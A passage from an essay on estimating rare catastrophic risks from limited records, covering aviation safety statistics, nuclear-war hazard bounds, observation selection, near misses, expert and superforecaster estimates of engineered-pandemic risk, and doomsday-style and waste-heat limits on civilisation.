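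The accident record leaves out some harm. Barnett and Reig Torra estimate that infections spread on planes led to about 4,760 deaths from Covid-19 between March 2020 and December 2022. That is about twelve times as many deaths as crashes would have caused in that time at Hayes's average rate. Barnett and Reig Torra kept these deaths separate from the safety trend, which is reasonable for a passenger deciding whether to fly. But anyone using the trend to judge aviation's effect on the whole world would miss them.

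### Where harm has grown

Lithium batteries are a growing problem on planes, although any one battery is very unlikely to overheat. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts 101 cases of batteries overheating on passenger aircraft in 2025. The average for 2020 to 2024 was 58 a year. Airbus estimates that passengers carried 20 to 25 billion electronic devices in 2025, which works out to about one case for every 200 to 250 million devices. A fire that may have started in a power bank destroyed an airliner on the ground in South Korea that year.

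Interference with satellite navigation has grown much faster than air traffic. IATA's figures show 67% more reports of jamming in 2025 than in 2023, and 193% more of spoofing, in which somebody transmits false signals that can mislead an aircraft about its position. Flights grew about 2% between 2024 and 2025. The interference figures count incidents rather than deaths, and IATA says that backup systems support safe operations. But people who jam signals can change their methods, whereas a faulty engine part stays fixed once engineers have redesigned it. Aviation's success with accidents is therefore weak evidence that constraint will keep up with deliberate attacks.

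### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

Boeing counts 31 fatal jet accidents in the past ten years. Chance alone would typically move such a count by about √31, or 5.6, so the underlying rate can be estimated to within about a third. Major powers have not fought a nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945, but that record can only rule out high rates of such wars.

If the hazard h is constant, the chance of such a record is e^(−81h). Setting this equal to 5% gives

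h = −ln(0.05) / 81 = 3.0 / 81 = 3.7% a year.

This is the 95% upper bound. Any higher constant hazard would have left less than a 5% chance of 81 years without a war.

| Yearly hazard | Average wait for a war | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 92% |
| 1% | 100 years | 44% |
| 3.7% | 27 years | 5% |
| 10% | 10 years | 0.03% |

The record is good evidence against a hazard of 10% but barely helps to distinguish between the first three rows. It favours 0.1% over 1% by only 92 to 44, or about 2 to 1. Someone who first thought these two equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about two-thirds. Favouring it by 20 to 1 would take about 330 years of peace, and lowering the upper bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 years.

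The record is even less useful for detecting a trend, which the argument about diverging risk requires. If the hazard had been 0.1% a year in 1945 and had doubled every 20 years since, it would now be about 1.7% a year, but the chance of having had no war would still be 64%. Having had no war is only 1.4 times as likely under a constant 0.1% hazard as under this rising one.

### Why survivors always have a clean record

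People can only observe histories in which no disaster has killed everyone, because such a disaster would leave nobody to record it. This effect is called observation selection. Plane crashes are different because people elsewhere survive to investigate them.

If 1,000 planets each face a 1% yearly hazard of extinction for 81 years, about 445 survive, compared with about 922 if the hazard is 0.1%. Historians on every surviving planet find a record of 81 years without an extinction. A survivor is certain to find this record under either hazard, so if the historians consider only that probability, the record favours neither hazard.

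Whether that is the right question is disputed. One can argue that the historians' existence is itself evidence, because historians are more likely to exist where the hazard is low. Counting that evidence restores the 2 to 1 ratio. The dispute matters less for dangers that would usually leave survivors. If one nuclear war in ten would kill everyone, the record still favours 0.1% over 1% by almost 2 to 1, because the other nine would have left people who remembered them. If half would, the ratio is about 1.6 to 1. Selection is therefore a serious problem for estimating the risk of extinction but a minor one for estimating the risk of most wars.

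### Near misses and incident counts

Near misses leave survivors and happen more often than disasters. Researchers can estimate the yearly risk of disaster by multiplying the number of near misses per year by the chance that one becomes a disaster. If a nuclear crisis happens once every ten years and has a 1% chance of leading to war, the risk of war is 0.1% a year. If the chance is 10%, the risk is 1% a year. Historians can count the crises, but they have to guess the chance that one leads to war, so most of the original uncertainty remains.

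Warnings can be valuable even without a good estimate of that chance. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Flight Safety Foundation partly blames a failure to act on earlier warning signals. Such cases show that near misses sometimes come before disasters, but estimating how often also requires counting the near misses that weren't followed by one.

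A rise in near misses can also be hard to interpret. Flight Safety Foundation lists four airliner accidents related to mid-air collisions in 2025, compared with three in the previous five years. Two of the four involved no collision, but cabin crew were seriously hurt when their aircraft manoeuvred after a collision alert. Those two cases could be evidence that the skies are more crowded or that a safeguard is working.

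Incident databases collect many smaller failures, which gives analysts enough cases to look for trends. Their main weakness is that the counts depend on who reports. Of the 289 battery incidents recorded from 2020 to 2024, 245 were in the United States, which is about 49 a year there and 9 a year everywhere else. In 2025 the United States recorded 60 and the rest of the world 41, increases of about a fifth and more than fourfold. The recovery of air travel after the pandemic may explain some of the difference, but better reporting outside the United States probably explains much of it, so the American increase is a safer guide to how fast the problem is growing.

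The threshold for counting an incident can also change. IATA counts aircraft damage as an accident if it exceeds $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's reserve value, whichever is lower. It has not raised the threshold for inflation since 2005, so less severe damage now counts, and the statistics understate how much safety has improved. Databases of AI failures or laboratory leaks are likely to have worse versions of both problems, because the fields are newer and have no equivalent of aviation's long-established reporting rules.

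### Asking forecasters

One way to estimate a danger with no record is to ask people. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Matt Clancy (2024) uses such estimates for viruses that people might engineer as weapons. They come from a tournament with 170 participants, half of them experts on the risks and half "superforecasters", people who had done well at short-term forecasting. Participants debated in groups and could revise their answers. Clancy uses the answers of up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts.

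Participants in the tournament estimated the chance that an engineered disease would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 0.25%, or about 0.04% a year. To convert such estimates into a risk of death, Clancy assumes that the danger jumps once the technology reaches a certain point, around 2037, and makes assumptions about how many people each pandemic would kill. On the superforecasters' figures, the jump adds 0.0021 percentage points to everyone's yearly risk of dying, equivalent to an extra pandemic every 48 years as deadly as Covid-19 was in 2021. On the experts' figures, it adds 0.0385 percentage points, or one such pandemic every two and a half years.

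Clancy compares these risks with the benefits of science. In his simplest version, a parent can delay science by a year, so that a child spends one year less in the dangerous period. Let d be the extra risk of death in that year. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so a year of science costs two lifetimes multiplied by d. In return, the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing rises by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through longer life. The costs and benefits are equal when

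2d = 0.125% + 0.261%, so d = 0.19%.

A fuller model puts the break-even level at about 0.15%. Both groups' forecasts are well below it, so their disagreement doesn't matter as long as civilisation survives. It matters a great deal for extinction, because the experts' estimate of the yearly risk is about 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, the experts' figures would make faster science a mistake for anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare, while the superforecasters' figures would make it a mistake only for someone who values the future enormously more than that.

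The main weakness of such forecasts is that nobody can check the most important ones. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For some other questions, they rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, which tests what participants know about each other's opinions rather than about viruses. Clancy considers the forecasts the best available and leans towards the superforecasters, but the groups' estimates still differed by a factor of 140 after long discussion, which suggests that at least one group has very little idea of the risk.

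### Reading a limit from past growth

Wim Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, tries to estimate how long civilisation has left without measuring any particular danger. One of his methods, the Doomsday Argument, treats people alive today as a random sample of everyone who will ever live. On that assumption, there is an even chance that more than half of all humans have already been born. About 117 billion have been born so far, so in that case fewer than 117 billion are still to come. At 134 million births a year, 117 billion more births would take about 873 years. Naudé calculates that they would take about 3,500 years if the birth rate falls sharply.

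Another method, from the astrophysicist Richard Gott, treats the present as a random moment in the life of industrial civilisation. Such a moment has a 95% chance of falling in the middle 95% of that lifetime. Naudé dates the start of industrial civilisation to 1700, 326 years ago, so there is a 95% chance that it has between 8 and about 13,000 years left (326/39 to 326 × 39).

Neither calculation uses information about weapons, diseases or safeguards, so disarmament or a new arms race would leave the answer unchanged. The answer depends on what is counted. Gott applied his method to the human species, which he took to be 200,000 years old, and got an upper limit of 7.8 million years, about 600 times Naudé's. Ken Olum, a critic of the Doomsday Argument, argues that a person is more likely to exist at all if humanity lasts a long time, which counts against an early end.

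Naudé's third limit comes from physics. All the energy people use ends up as heat. The world uses about 18 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 121,500 terawatts from the Sun. If energy use grows 2.3% a year, the waste heat would be enough to boil the oceans in about 414 years. At 1.8% a year, Naudé's figure for economic growth since 1750, that would take about 530 years. If an artificial superintelligence raised economic growth to 35% a year, Naudé estimates that growth would reach the limit in 26 to 30 years.

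The arithmetic is a sound argument that energy use on Earth can't keep growing exponentially for many centuries. It is not an estimate of when civilisation will end, because it assumes that people keep using more energy while the planet becomes too hot to live on. Naudé calls the assumption of continued growth "heroic". As with Malthus's 112 million Britons, growth has to slow before it reaches the impossible figure. A disaster could slow it, or people could decide to use less energy.
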